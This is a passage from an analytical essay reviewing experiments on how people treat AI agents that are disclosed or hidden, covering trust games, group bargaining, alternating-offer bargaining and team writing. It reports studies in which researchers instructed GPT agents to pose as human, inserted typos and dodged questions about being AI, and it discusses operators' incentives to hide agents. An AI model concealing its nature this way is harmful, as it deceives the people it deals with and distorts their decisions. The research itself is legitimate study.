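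Without labels, a selector can't tell bots from humans, so she keeps a single record for both. That record rises to 14.8 after she plays the bot and falls to 13.7 after she plays the human. However long she plays, she will expect about the same return from both kinds of partner, somewhere between what the bots return and what the humans return. Selectors in Study 1 believed roughly the same thing.

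Jiang and colleagues fitted the model to selectors' estimates and found that separate expectations for humans and bots predicted the estimates better than a single shared expectation, but only in the labeled groups. With labels, disappointment with humans hardly affected what selectors expected from bots. The bots' generosity still raised expectations of humans somewhat in Study 2, but not in Study 3. The fitted learning rates are approximate because the model assumes that selectors learned only from the candidate they chose, although they saw both candidates' returns.

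A label should therefore help people learn only when they deal with both humans and AIs. The experiment with fair, selfish and cooperative GPT-4 agents fits this. The first version of that work, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), also tested students who knew only that their partners might be humans or machines. The pattern was much the same as with labels. Each student met only one kind of partner over the ten rounds, so they had no other kind to confuse it with.

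People also need to see what each partner did. In the common-pot game in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, players saw only the group's total, so even with a clear label they could not tell whether the AI gave more than the others.

### Why the bias lasted in the 2019 study

In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, people cooperated less with a labeled bot throughout all 50 rounds. Talal Rahwan, one of the study's senior authors, said in Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots*, "No matter what the algorithm did, people just stuck to their prejudice." Two of his co-authors, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan, later worked on the partner-choice experiments, in which people overcame their initial bias well within ten rounds. The length of the game can't explain the difference, but several other features could.

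Each player in the 2019 experiment had the same partner throughout, so she could judge that partner by its moves and did not need a label to tell its record apart from anyone else's, though the label could still bias her. She also never saw a human and a bot side by side, so she could not discover that the bot was the better partner.

The two games also reward different responses to a generous machine. A selector who learns that bots return 19 points earns more by choosing them. A player who learns that her partner tends to cooperate may be tempted to defect, especially if the partner is an AI, as Karpus and colleagues found. This difference is probably an important part of the explanation, even though the 2019 bot was hard to keep exploiting. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) offers some support from a repeated trust game, where players also gain by finding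 a reliable partner. Participants had no initial preference for humans or AI, came to trust the AI more over repeated play, and tolerated its lapses better than a human's.

The bots differed too. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues used a bot that adapted to its partner, so people's early defections may have made it less cooperative. The GPT-4o bots could not remember earlier rounds, so selectors who had avoided them for several rounds still got the same generous offers.

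Finally, players in the 2019 study could not talk to the bot. Conversation matters a great deal for cooperation with an AI, but cooperation may improve over time without it. Anwar and Georgalos had people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas without chat against GPT-5.2, which was disclosed as an AI. Both sides cooperated in 34% of rounds in the first three games and 52% in the last three. This rise may not mean that a bias against AI faded, since people also cooperate more with other humans as they gain experience with such games. Conversation does not reliably prevent the initial bias. In Jiang and colleagues' study, people choosing a partner read a reply from every candidate but still avoided labeled bots at first.

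No experiment has varied these features one at a time. A useful test would pair each person with one labeled GPT-4o bot for the whole partner-selection game and let them choose to keep their points. If the initial bias persisted, the chance to compare humans and bots would seem to be the crucial difference.

### When the AI is the worse partner

Labels helped the bots in these experiments because the bots were reliably generous. Jiang and colleagues gave the same instructions to five other language models, and four of the five also returned more than humans did. But a company could deploy an agent that promises 19 points and returns 5. If the human candidates still returned 11, labels would let selectors learn that the agent returns less and avoid it. Without labels, selectors would partly blame the humans and keep investing in the agent when it did not deserve it.

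This gives operators different incentives from those in the 2019 study, where concealment helped a cooperative bot. Over repeated dealings, operators have a reason to disclose that a good agent is an AI, if they can accept a slow start, and to hide a bad one among humans.

The slow start may be a bigger obstacle in practice than it was in the game. Selectors saw what both candidates would have returned, so even someone who never chose a bot could learn that bots were generous. The furniture maker's owner sees only how the haulier she hired performs, so if she avoids the AI haulier from the start, she may never learn that it was better. She may also wait weeks for each outcome, whereas selectors saw the returns after every round. But she can ask for a tracking link or cancel a late delivery, while selectors could not check on a candidate or take their points back. The game therefore shows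 how people learn whom to trust with a task, but not whether they would supervise a labeled AI less as its record improved.

The label "AI" may also be too broad. All the bots in a group ran on the same model and behaved alike, so what a selector learned from one applied to the rest. Real agents differ in their models, instructions and operators. If the owner has used one careless AI haulier and one careful one, and knows only that both are AIs, she will blame the careful one for some of the other's mistakes, just as selectors confused humans with hidden bots. To judge each haulier separately, she would need to know which company runs each agent.

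## Bargaining with a counterpart labelled as AI

After choosing a haulier, the furniture maker's owner still has to agree on a price, and every pound she saves is a pound less for the haulier. If she knows an AI agent is negotiating for the haulier, she might be less willing to make a deal, or she might make one but offer less.

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* reports an experiment that measured both, with 2,234 people in the US.

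### Splitting 12 points between three players

Groups of three players had to divide 12 points, and any two players could agree on a division without the third. They could not talk. Each player proposed a division by clicking a cell on a grid, and the deal was final once at least two players had stayed on the same cell for ten seconds. Anyone not on that cell got nothing. A point was worth about 25 pence at the start of a round, and its value fell steadily to zero over two minutes. Each group played ten rounds, and one randomly chosen round determined each player's bonus.

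Suppose Ann proposes 6 points for herself, 4 for Ben and 2 for Cara, and Ben clicks the same cell. Cara has ten seconds to join them and take her 2 points, or to tempt one of them away with a better proposal. If she does neither, she gets nothing.

Each player's screen labelled the other two players as human or AI, but every player was human. Players couldn't see their own label, because the screen showed them only as "You". A player labelled as AI therefore had no way of knowing it and no reason to start out bargaining differently. The researchers assigned people to positions at random and rotated the labels across positions, so any systematic difference in earnings between the labels must have started with how other players reacted to them. Players labelled as AI may have changed their own bargaining later, after others had treated them worse, but the label would still be the original cause.

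About 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether their "AI" opponents were really AIs, which probably made the measured effect slightly smaller. Nearly a third of those who joined a group were left out of the analysis, mostly because they or a group member dropped out. Still, the final sample had 1,116 people shown as human and 1,118 shown as AI, almost exactly the planned even split, so there is little sign that one label led more people to drop out.

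### Worse terms more than exclusion

In groups that included both labels, players shown as AI earned an average of 72.5 pence per round, about 18% less than the 87.9 pence earned by players shown as human (d = 0.44, close to a medium effect). Delay does not explain the difference, since points were worth about 21 pence at the time of agreement for both kinds of player.

Players shown as AI were part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for players shown as human. When they were part of it, they earned 87.3 pence, compared with 99.6 pence. To see how much each difference contributed to the gap, the researchers multiplied it by the average of the other quantity:

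exclusion: (0.882 − 0.835) × (99.6 + 87.3) ÷ 2 = 4.4 pence, or 29% of the gap

worse terms: (99.6 − 87.3) × (0.882 + 0.835) ÷ 2 = 10.6 pence, or 71% of the gap

(The total is 15.0 pence and not 15.4 because this calculation gives equal weight to each round instead of each person.)

Players usually included the player labelled as AI in the deal but gave it a smaller share, so a study that checked only whether people represented by AI took part in agreements would miss most of their loss. In contrast, when Baranski, Geraldes and colleagues ran the same kind of game with groups of women and men, women earned less mainly because others left them out of deals.

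Even when all three players joined the deal, as they did in 58% of the agreements with complete records, players shown as human earned 11.7 pence more than those shown as AI. A player in Cara's position accepts such a deal because the alternative is usually getting nothing. The last player to join got 2.6 points less on average than the first, but players shown as AI were not noticeably more likely to join last. They still got about half a point less after the researchers accounted for joining order.

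The unequal treatment began with the opening offers. When players shown as human faced one opponent of each label, their first proposal of the round gave 3.33 points to the "human" and 2.39 to the "AI". Players shown as AI made similar proposals (3.23 and 2.58), as expected, since players did not know their own label. Both groups also proposed to keep more than an equal share, which would have been 4 points.

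The gap in earnings did not clearly narrow over ten rounds. In the partner-choice experiments, people overcame an initial preference for humans once they saw that the bots returned more. In the bargaining experiment, the players labelled "AI" were people, so participants could not discover that AIs were better partners than expected.

The experiment cannot show why people offered the "AI" players less. They may have expected an AI to settle for less, which would make a low offer good strategy, or they may have felt that an AI deserved less.

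### The predictions that failed

The researchers registered five predictions before the experiment. The results clearly supported two: that players labelled as AI would earn less and get lower opening offers.

The researchers also predicted that players facing one opponent labelled human and one labelled AI would more often make two-player deals with the "human". Players who were themselves labelled human made 62.9% of their two-player deals with the "human". For players labelled AI, the share was 52.8%, which is compatible with no preference. The difference is surprising because both groups saw the same pair of labels on their screens. A likely explanation is that a deal needs two willing parties. In a group with two "humans" and one "AI", each "human" is the other's only "human" opponent, so any preference for humans is mutual. In a group with two "AIs" and one "human", each "AI" may prefer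 the "human", but the "human" sees two "AIs" and has no reason to favour either.

The researchers also predicted that people would keep more points for themselves in two-player deals with an AI than with a human. People kept 5.37 points with an "AI" and 5.26 with a "human", but the difference was not significant (p = 0.089). It would have been significant for points but not for money under the one-sided test the researchers had originally planned, so the evidence is weak at best.

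The last failed prediction matters most for agents that work for someone. Some groups read that they might include AI agents, and others read that some players might have delegated their decisions to an AI agent. The researchers expected a smaller gap when the description mentioned delegation, because the AI would be acting for a person. The gap was 14.8 pence with that description and 16.0 pence with the other. This difference could easily be due to chance, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out that delegation cut the gap by as much as half.

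### Alternating offers against a GPT agent

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) used two-sided bargaining and a real AI agent running on GPT-5.4. The 78 participants at the University of Osaka, mostly students, each played ten rounds. A third bargained with other people, a third with the agent, and a third with the agent under a rule that could pass its earnings on to a person. Participants knew which kind of opponent they had.

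In each round, two players divide 100 points. Player one makes an offer in stage 1. If player two rejects it, player two makes an offer in stage 2. If player one rejects that, player one makes a final offer in stage 3, and if player two rejects it, both get nothing. Delay hurts player two more, because at each new stage player one's points are multiplied by 0.6 and player two's by 0.4.

Suppose player one opens by offering 40 points and keeping 60:

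| | What happens | Player one earns | Player two earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stage 1** | Player two accepts 40 | 60 | 40 |
| **Stage 2** | She rejects it, proposes 50–50, and he accepts | 50 × 0.6 = 30 | 50 × 0.4 = 20 |
| **Stage 3** | He rejects that, offers 40 again, and she accepts | 60 × 0.36 = 21.6 | 40 × 0.16 = 6.4 |

Player two cannot gain by rejecting an offer of 40, because even getting all 100 points in stage 2 would be worth only 40 to her. If she rejects it, she either misunderstands the game or is willing to give up points to punish an unequal split.

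If both players cared only about money, player one could offer much less, about 16 points. In stage 3, player two would accept almost nothing, so player one could count on about 100 × 0.36 = 36 points by waiting. Player two would therefore have to offer him 60 points in stage 2, since 60 × 0.6 = 36. She would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 to her in stage 1, so she would accept an opening offer of 16.

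Fu and colleagues found that human players opened with an average offer of 41.7 points to a human and 38.2 to an AI agent. After controlling for the round and for personal characteristics such as age, they found a difference of 3.8 points (standard error 1.4). People proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to humans but only 9 of 130 to the agent.

When people responded to an opening offer, the opponent's identity seemed to matter less. They accepted 85.3% of offers below 50 points from humans and 86.0% of those from the agent.

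Both comparisons change the partner as well as the label, so differences in the partner's behaviour could affect the results. The agent opened with exactly 40 points in 253 of 260 cases, while human offers varied, so the similar acceptance rates could hide a label effect. Experience may also explain part of the gap in offers. In a separate test by Fu and colleagues, the model accepted 98% of offers of 38 points, and people who played it repeatedly could learn how low an offer it would accept. The estimated gap was only about 2 points in the first round, but the estimates are too noisy to show that it grew afterwards.

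In the last five rounds, people were less likely to accept a low offer from a human than from the agent. Fu and colleagues suggest that people increasingly saw a low human offer as a deliberate slight. Participants who faced the agent also reported less anger and disappointment, and fewer said they had punished unfair offers. But the agent's offer was nearly always the same, so these participants may have learned that protesting was pointless. However, Fu and colleagues also cite a repeated-game study by Borthakur, Diep and Plaks in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans.

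### When a person receives the agent's earnings

The comparison between the two groups that played the agent is cleaner, because both faced the same model and knew it was an AI. One group knew the agent's points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the other, each participant had a 50% chance of being paid what an agent had earned against someone else, instead of their own earnings, so rejecting an agent's offer might lose another participant money.

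Having a beneficiary made no clear difference to the offers people made, which averaged 38.3 points compared with 38.2 without one. But people accepted 97.6% of the agent's offers below 50 points when there was a beneficiary, rejecting three, compared with 86.0% when there wasn't, rejecting 18. Self-interest does not explain this difference, because the rule also halved the chance that a responder's own earnings would count, so she stood to lose less by rejecting an offer. Each group had only 26 people, though, and the evidence is weaker once the analysis accounts for each person making several decisions (p < 0.05 instead of p < 0.001).

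Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues (2024), in *Ultimatum bargaining*, studied a simpler game with a single offer, where both players get nothing if the responder rejects it. People generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people, maximised its own gains or was not explained. But they were more willing to give up higher payoffs when a human would receive the algorithm's earnings. Similarly, von Schenk and colleagues found that people reciprocate more with a machine that earns for a human.

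These results seem to conflict with the group bargaining experiment, where saying that the AI acted for a person made no detectable difference. Part of the reason may be that helping the beneficiary requires a sacrifice in some decisions but not in others. A responder who accepts the agent's offer of 40 points helps the beneficiary and earns more than she would by rejecting it. A proposer who raises her offer from 38 to 42 gives up some of her own points. The beneficiary barely affected proposals in Fu and colleagues' experiment, and everyone in the group game was a proposer. But this cannot be the full explanation, because people in Ozkes and colleagues' experiment did give up money.

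The beneficiaries also differed in their connection to the AI. In the Osaka experiment, the beneficiary was a fellow participant who had nothing to do with the agent's offers. In the group game, the person behind the AI had supposedly chosen to let it decide. People may feel less sympathy for someone who sent a machine to bargain for them. Dvorak and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the penalty for ChatGPT was larger when the person it played for had chosen to use it. The group game is probably the better guide to how the furniture maker's owner would behave, because the haulier she faces would also have chosen to let an AI decide.

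Participants also had to work out that a person would gain or lose. The description in the group game mentioned delegated decisions but did not stress that a person would receive the money. The Osaka instructions did not spell out the consequence for other participants either. Most people understood the rule, but many said it had not influenced them much. People might treat an agent better than either experiment suggests if it states plainly whose money is at stake.

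In the Osaka experiment, people accepted low offers from an agent with a beneficiary more often than low offers from a human (97.6% compared with 85.3%), so it would also be misleading to say that the beneficiary "restored" fairness. Rejecting a human's low offer punishes the person responsible, but rejecting an agent's low offer hurts only the uninvolved person who would have received the money. People might therefore accept offers from an agent with a sympathetic beneficiary that they would refuse from the beneficiary in person.

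Some people would rather not bargain with an AI at all. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) let people choose whether to respond to an offer from a human, a human with AI support, or an AI that decided alone for a passive human. According to Fu and colleagues, many chose a human opponent even when it cost them money, and even though the AI was acting for a person.

### Negotiating in free conversation

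The players in these games could not talk, but the owner and the haulier's agent would exchange emails. She could ask why the price had gone up, and the agent could explain, flatter or bluff. Conversation made a large difference to cooperation with an AI in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, and it might reduce the penalty in bargaining too. Talking also gives people more chances to recognise an undisclosed AI.

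No experiment seems to have let people negotiate freely with the same AI agent while telling some of them it was an AI and hiding this from others. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026), an article on research methods, describes it as an open question whether people respond to warmth and dominance from an AI agent as they would from a human, and calls the evidence mixed.

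In *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*, Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 290 people chat with AI agents, and some of the participants negotiated a salary and start date with an AI hiring manager. The researchers varied whether people could sometimes see the agent's reasoning. This affected people's experience of the conversation more than their own personality did. Like the other experiments closest to this question, the study did not test the effect of learning that the agent is an AI.

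In *Brave new procurement deals*, people played suppliers negotiating with a chatbot buyer. A competitive chatbot got bigger discounts, better payment terms and faster deals than a collaborative one, but suppliers trusted it less and were less keen to deal with it again. A future test of disclosure would therefore have to keep the chatbot's negotiating style the same whether or not people are told it is an AI.

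### The incentive to hide an agent

In the group game, a player did better to appear human whatever the other two players appeared to be. The researchers' averages for each type of group give these earnings per round:

| The other two players appear as | Earnings when shown as AI | Earnings when shown as human | Gain from appearing human |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two humans** | 65.9p | 80.5p | 14.6p |
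| **One human, one AI** | 75.6p | 88.2p | 12.6p |
| **Two AIs** | 76.8p | 87.3p | 10.5p |

If a person's earnings through an agent followed the same pattern, hiding the agent would raise them by between 14% and 22%. The gain would be largest for someone whose opponents both appear human, so early users of agents would gain the most from hiding them. But even if the other two players openly used AI, the third would still earn more by concealing it. Voluntary disclosure would therefore be hard to sustain, because anyone who disclosed would earn less, whatever the others did.

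Most of the gain from hiding an AI label comes at the other players' expense. In a group with one player shown as AI, the two shown as human earned 88.2 pence each. When all three appeared human, each earned 80.5 pence. By hiding the label, the player shown as AI would therefore gain 14.6 pence and the other two would lose 7.7 pence each, leaving the group's total almost unchanged. The argument from the 2019 cooperation experiment, that concealment can benefit both sides, mostly does not apply to bargaining over a fixed sum.

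When an agent bargains for a person, there is a fairness argument for concealment that did not apply to a machine playing for itself. If a haulier gets a worse price just because an agent writes his emails, other people's attitudes to AI have cost him money. Withholding the agent's identity would then be more like a blind audition, because it would keep those attitudes from affecting the price.

But an agent's identity can also matter to the bargaining itself. In the alternating-offer game, player one had the stronger position partly because he lost less from delay. An agent that loses almost nothing by exchanging emails all night may be more patient than a human haulier who wants to finish and go home. If the owner thinks she is dealing with a tired human, she may hold out for a concession she won't get. Hiding the agent's identity would then protect the haulier from her prejudice, but it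 would also deprive her of information she could reasonably use.

The Osaka results suggest that an operator could sometimes gain more by adding information than by hiding it. When the agent made the offer, people accepted it more often if its earnings might go to a person. A haulier whose agent quotes prices might therefore benefit from saying that the agent is an AI and that the money supports a two-person family firm. This would probably help less when the customer names the price, because having a human beneficiary did not clearly raise people's offers. It may not help a large company, since customers may care less about its profits than students cared about a fellow participant's pay.

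A real agent may also bargain better or worse than the person it represents, which the group experiment could not measure because people made every decision. If the haulier's agent negotiates well enough, he may still gain overall despite the penalty for disclosure. If he hides that it is an AI and the owner finds out, he may lose her business, a risk that nobody in these games faced.

Participants in the group game seemed fairly open to using such agents themselves. When asked afterwards whether they would let an AI negotiate for them in future, they averaged 4.11 on a six-point agreement scale. People who would delegate a negotiation but expect others to treat an AI's side worse have a reason to delegate without disclosing it, as some of Dvorak and colleagues' participants seem to have done.

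## Work teams that were not told their partner was an AI

An undisclosed AI can also be a colleague. Suppose the furniture maker's bookkeeper has to write the spring catalogue with someone she knows only through a shared document and a chat window. She can instruct this colleague, delegate whole pages to them, correct their sentences or accept them unread. The players in the games mostly could not do these things. Ju and Aral put people in nearly the bookkeeper's position.

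### Forty minutes in a shared workspace

In October 2024, Ju and Aral had 2,234 participants in the US make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. They randomly assigned 1,258 participants to work with an AI agent running on GPT-4o and the other 976 to work with another participant. Each team had 40 minutes, and participants learned whether their partner was a human or an AI only at the end of a survey after the task.

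The left side of the screen showed the advertisement, which had an image, a headline, a main text and a description. Partners could pick one of seven stock images or generate a new one. The right side was a chat window. Either partner could change any part of the ad, and the other saw the change at once. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to send a message, edit the text, choose or generate an image, or wait. The agent could not submit a finished ad, so a person with an AI partner always made the final decision. In human pairs, both partners had to confirm a submission.

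Ju and Aral instructed the agent to pretend to be human and write informally, with shorthand such as "nah" and "lol". They also told it to consult its partner before taking any action and to prioritize keeping the partner engaged over acting. The last two instructions affect how much the results can show about people.

The researchers counted each participant's messages and had a language model sort them by content. It classed messages about the ad or how to organise the work as task-oriented, and social or emotional messages as interpersonal. The researchers also counted each participant's direct edits to the text.

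They calculated delegation, the partner's share of the text work, from the number of characters each side contributed:

delegation = 1 − (characters the participant contributed ÷ all characters contributed)

A person who types 160 of the 400 characters in a draft has delegated 60% of the text. In a human pair, each person writes what the other doesn't, so average delegation is always 50%. In teams with an AI, the researchers attributed text to the agent when more than ten characters appeared at once, because the agent inserted text in blocks while people typed it. This rule could attribute text that a person pasted in to the agent, so it may overstate delegation somewhat.

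### How people worked with an AI partner

People with an AI partner sent 62% more messages than people with a human partner. About 45% of their messages were task-oriented, compared with 36% in human pairs. They made 62% fewer direct edits to the text and left 58% of the text work to their partner, compared with 50%. (Ju and Aral's introduction puts the first and third differences at 56% and 73%, probably because it compares raw averages and the other figures come from a regression with control variables.)

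People working with the AI typically sent it requests, such as for an image of a professional at a desk. People in human pairs apologised for delays and discussed whether blue or green would look better. Ju and Aral call the pattern in the AI pairs a delegation workflow, in which people direct their partner and do less of the writing themselves.

The researchers assigned partners at random, so the AI partner caused these differences. But the instructions to the agent probably account for some of them. An agent that asks permission before every change and asks questions when its partner is silent will get many replies, many of them about the task. An agent that acted first and reported afterwards might have received far fewer instructions from its partner.

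People also stayed active in part of the job, making about seven more image edits with an AI partner than with a human one, on a baseline of 28. The extra editing may have been sensible, since independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.33 points higher than the human pairs' on a seven-point scale, but their images 0.13 points lower. A person working with the agent produced about 5.8 ads, while two people working together produced 7.6, or 3.8 each.

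### What the recognition regression says

As mentioned earlier, 94.5% of people with an AI partner counted as recognising it, and 57.6% of people with a human partner judged correctly. To see whether recognition went along with different behaviour, Ju and Aral estimated

outcome = b₀ + b₁ × AI + b₂ × correct + b₃ × (AI × correct) + controls

Here "AI" is 1 for people with an AI partner and 0 for everyone else, and "correct" is 1 for people who judged their partner's identity correctly. The coefficient b₃ on its own is not the difference between people who recognised the AI and people who did not. It measures how much larger that difference is than the corresponding one in human pairs. To get the difference among people with an AI partner, you have to add b₂:

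messages: 11.45 + 3.90 = 15.35 more

text edits: 150.6 + 53.5 = 204.1 more

delegation: 0.056 − 0.012 = 0.044, or about 4 percentage points more

Adding up the coefficients for all four groups gives the following predictions:

| Partner was | Participant believed | Messages | Task-oriented share | Text edits | Text left to partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Human** | Human | 21.0 | 36.0% | 1,686 | 47.1% |
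| **Human** | AI | 17.1 | 37.1% | 1,633 | 48.3% |
| **AI** | Human | 20.3 | 41.5% | 477 | 52.6% |
| **AI** | AI | 35.7 | 46.5% | 682 | 57.0% |

(The levels describe a reference person whose control variables are all zero, which is why delegation in human pairs does not average 50%. The differences between rows are more meaningful.)

Ju and Aral conclude that knowing their partner is an AI leads people to direct it more, delegate more to it and oversee it more closely. If they are right, telling the bookkeeper that her colleague is an AI should lead her to hand over more of the catalogue and check more of the AI's work.

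### Why recognition may not be the cause

About 414 people with a human partner were counted as believing that it was an AI, and they provide a test of this conclusion. They sent about four fewer messages than people who correctly took their partner for a human, and their delegation, edits and share of task-oriented messages did not differ significantly. If believing that a partner is an AI makes people give more instructions and hand over more work, this group should have done both.

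More messages were associated with correctly identifying the partner, whether human or AI, as one would expect if conversation helps people work out who they are dealing with. This evidence is not decisive, because a human partner may respond badly to orders, which could discourage someone who would happily have given them to an AI.

How active a person was could explain all three differences among people with an AI partner. A participant who works throughout the session sends more messages and types more text than one who spends half of it looking at another browser tab. She also gets more text from the agent, because it is instructed to wait for her agreement before acting. Each time it acts, a finished sentence appears in the ad all at once, which a human could do only by pasting. She therefore delegates more and has better evidence that her partner is an AI, so delegation may have led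 to recognition instead of the other way round.

Familiarity with chatbots could also be the explanation. Ju and Aral raise this possibility and describe this part of their analysis as "post hoc and correlational", but they are not always as cautious in their conclusions about awareness.

The evidence for closer oversight is the weakest part. An "edit" in this experiment is a single text input event. If most events were keystrokes, 204 edits amount to typing perhaps 35 or 40 words over 40 minutes, and some of those words may not have been corrections. The large drop in editing with an AI partner also appears among people who mistook the AI for a human. They made about 1,200 fewer edits than people who correctly believed they had a human partner. That drop must come mostly from how the agent worked, since these people did not think they had an AI to rely on.

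All of these comparisons also depend on a very small group, the about 69 of 1,258 people with an AI partner who did not recognise it as an AI. Some of the 1,189 people counted as recognising it may have been undecided and chosen the midpoint of the scale.

Missing answers could matter even more. In a second paper on the same 1,258 people, *Personality Pairing Improves Human-AI Collaboration*, Ju and Aral (2026) report that 85% of participants completed the survey that contained the question. Yet the recognition regressions for messages and edits include all 2,234 people. If 15% of those with an AI partner gave no answer, that is about 190 people, far more than the 69 non-recognisers. It is unclear how the researchers classified them.

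A better test would tell a random half of the participants at the start that their partner was an AI, and keep the agent's behaviour the same in both groups. It would also plant errors in the agent's text, such as a wrong date for the report, and count how many people caught them before submitting. Other experiments have randomly varied the label on finished work, but not in a live collaboration like this one.

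### Why other teams could not spot the AI

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, found that concealing an AI colleague can be fairly easy, although Ju and Aral's recognition rate might suggest that it is hardly possible. Their 905 participants, mostly from Europe, Africa and North America, joined ten-minute text chats in groups of three. Some groups were entirely human, and others contained one or two AI agents. Everyone appeared under the name Kevin, Stuart or Bob, and nobody knew that any teammate might be an AI.

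The groups ranked items for surviving a plane crash in the snow, debated whether a self-driving car should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians, or invented a film plot. Afterwards, participants marked each teammate as "Human", "AI" or "Not sure". They marked 30.8% of the AI teammates and 27.6% of the human teammates as AI.

Two closely related papers that used GPT-5-based agents report similar detection rates. In *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), people detected 25.5% of supportive agents and 31.6% of contrarian ones. In *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), they detected 28.8% of supportive agents and 23.7% of contrarian ones. Evidently, neither manner makes an agent easier to detect than the other.

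Part of the gap between 94.5% and 30.8% comes from the scoring. Unlike Ju and Aral, Yan and colleagues counted undecided people as failing to identify the AI. Counting "Not sure" as "AI" in the second experiment makes the two easier to compare:

| Experiment and scoring | AI partners taken for AI | Human partners taken for AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ju and Aral, undecided counts as AI** | 94.5% | 42.4% | 52 points |
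| **Yan and colleagues, "Not sure" counts as AI** | 47.6% | 44.2% | 3 points |
| **Yan and colleagues, "Not sure" does not count as AI** | 30.8% | 27.6% | 3 points |

When scored similarly, participants in the two experiments suspected their human partners of being AI about equally often. But Ju and Aral's participants suspected AI partners far more often than human ones, while Yan and colleagues' participants suspected them barely more often. The difference in scoring therefore explains some of the gap in the headline rates, but almost none of the gap in how well people could tell an AI from a human.

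The most obvious explanation for the rest is what people could see. Ju and Aral's participants watched their partner work, and blocks of text appearing at once are a strong clue that a partner is an AI. The agents in the group chats only sent messages of up to 20 words. Yan and colleagues also disguised them more thoroughly, having them make small spelling mistakes, mention everyday human experiences and laugh off questions about whether they were an AI. Each agent checked the chat about every 25 seconds and posted only half the time, so that its timing was irregular.

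People in the advertising experiment also had four times as much time and only one partner. Their teams exchanged about 104 messages on average, compared with about 35 per group in the chats that Yan and colleagues later analysed. The underlying models also differed. No experiment has varied these features separately, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

How easily an operator can conceal an agent probably depends a great deal on the setting. A bookkeeper would have a good chance of noticing that the colleague writing the catalogue beside her is an AI, while a sales clerk who gets three short emails a week from an agent would have much less to go on.

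### Clues that people missed

People in the group chats failed to identify the AI even though clues were available. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) analysed the judgments of 786 of the same participants. They measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones using d′, which compares how often people say "AI" about an AI with how often they say it about a human. A value of 0 means they cannot tell the two apart. Participants scored 0.12, which was not reliably above zero. The same calculation with Ju and Aral's percentages gives about 1.8. Knowledge about AI, personality and education made no detectable difference.

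A statistical model that used only features of the conversation did far better. In groups of two humans and one AI, it correctly identified the AI 95.3% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from guessing. It did just as well without data on response times.

People relied on the wrong features to identify AI teammates. They were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but in the mixed groups response time did not reliably distinguish AIs from humans. They were less likely to suspect teammates whose writing scored as more conversational, although the AIs' writing scored higher. The AIs also used a more positive tone, a more varied vocabulary and fewer function words (such as "the" and "of"), which few people would think to count in a ten-minute chat.

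The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because the researchers built the model from conversations in which they already knew who was an AI, and the participants had no such examples. In Jiang and colleagues' partner-choice game, labels let people learn how bots typically behaved. Perhaps the bookkeeper would get better at spotting an undisclosed AI if she had first worked with several disclosed ones. Yan and colleagues did not test the effect of repeated experience.

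They suggest that people assume a fluent conversation partner is human until something makes them suspicious. Participants did label teammates "human" more often than "AI", but they also labelled more than a quarter of the human teammates "AI", so people give up this assumption fairly easily once they are asked about it in a survey. Nobody asked participants during the chat, when suspicion would have affected how they worked.

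### How undetected agents changed their teams

Yan and colleagues gave each agent either a supportive or a contrarian persona. Supportive agents praised ideas, asked for opinions and tried to build agreement. Contrarian agents challenged or dismissed suggestions and occasionally made remarks such as "whatever". The researchers used a questionnaire to measure psychological safety, meaning how safe people felt speaking up and taking risks in the group. Two raters who did not know which groups contained AIs scored the quality of the discussion.

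Both personas changed the groups, but the effects of the contrarian one depended on the task. The regression coefficients give these differences from all-human groups doing the same task, in standard deviations:

| Outcome and AI teammates | Film plot | Ethical dilemma | Survival ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Discussion quality, one supportive AI** | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
| **Discussion quality, one contrarian AI** | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
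| **Psychological safety, one contrarian AI** | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| **Psychological safety, two contrarian AIs** | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.60 |

Yan and colleagues describe the harm from contrarian agents as consistent, but the figures they emphasise are for the film plot, the reference task in their regression. A single contrarian agent seems to have harmed the other two discussions much less, although the differences between tasks are no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The benefit of a supportive agent varies less between tasks.

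Participants also did each task alone before and after the discussion, which shows whether the group had helped them. In the survival ranking, people who had worked with another human and a contrarian AI improved more than people from all-human groups, by about 0.85 standard deviations. People who had worked with two supportive AIs also improved more, by 0.62. An unpleasant, contrarian teammate may help when a problem has a correct answer, but disagreement cannot be the whole explanation for these gains. There were no such gains in the other two tasks.

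The effects on psychological safety and discussion quality remained after the researchers controlled for how accurately people identified their teammates. Yan and colleagues call this the "social blindspot", since an AI can influence a group whose members do not realise it is there. The control for accuracy is crude, because each person judged only two teammates and every "Not sure" counted as an error. But the main finding doesn't depend on this control, because the researchers assigned the personas at random and most people did not identify the agents.

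Yan and colleagues argue that disclosure alone is insufficient, but they told no group about its AI members, so their experiment cannot show whether disclosure would have weakened this influence. A participant who knew that the dismissive "Stuart" was a machine might have shrugged off his remarks, or might have been just as discouraged, as the ineffective labels on the flattering chatbot suggest.

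The experiment also included no human teammate instructed to be supportive or contrarian. It therefore measures the effect of adding a teammate with a strong, fixed manner, and a rude human might have spoiled the film-plot discussion just as badly.

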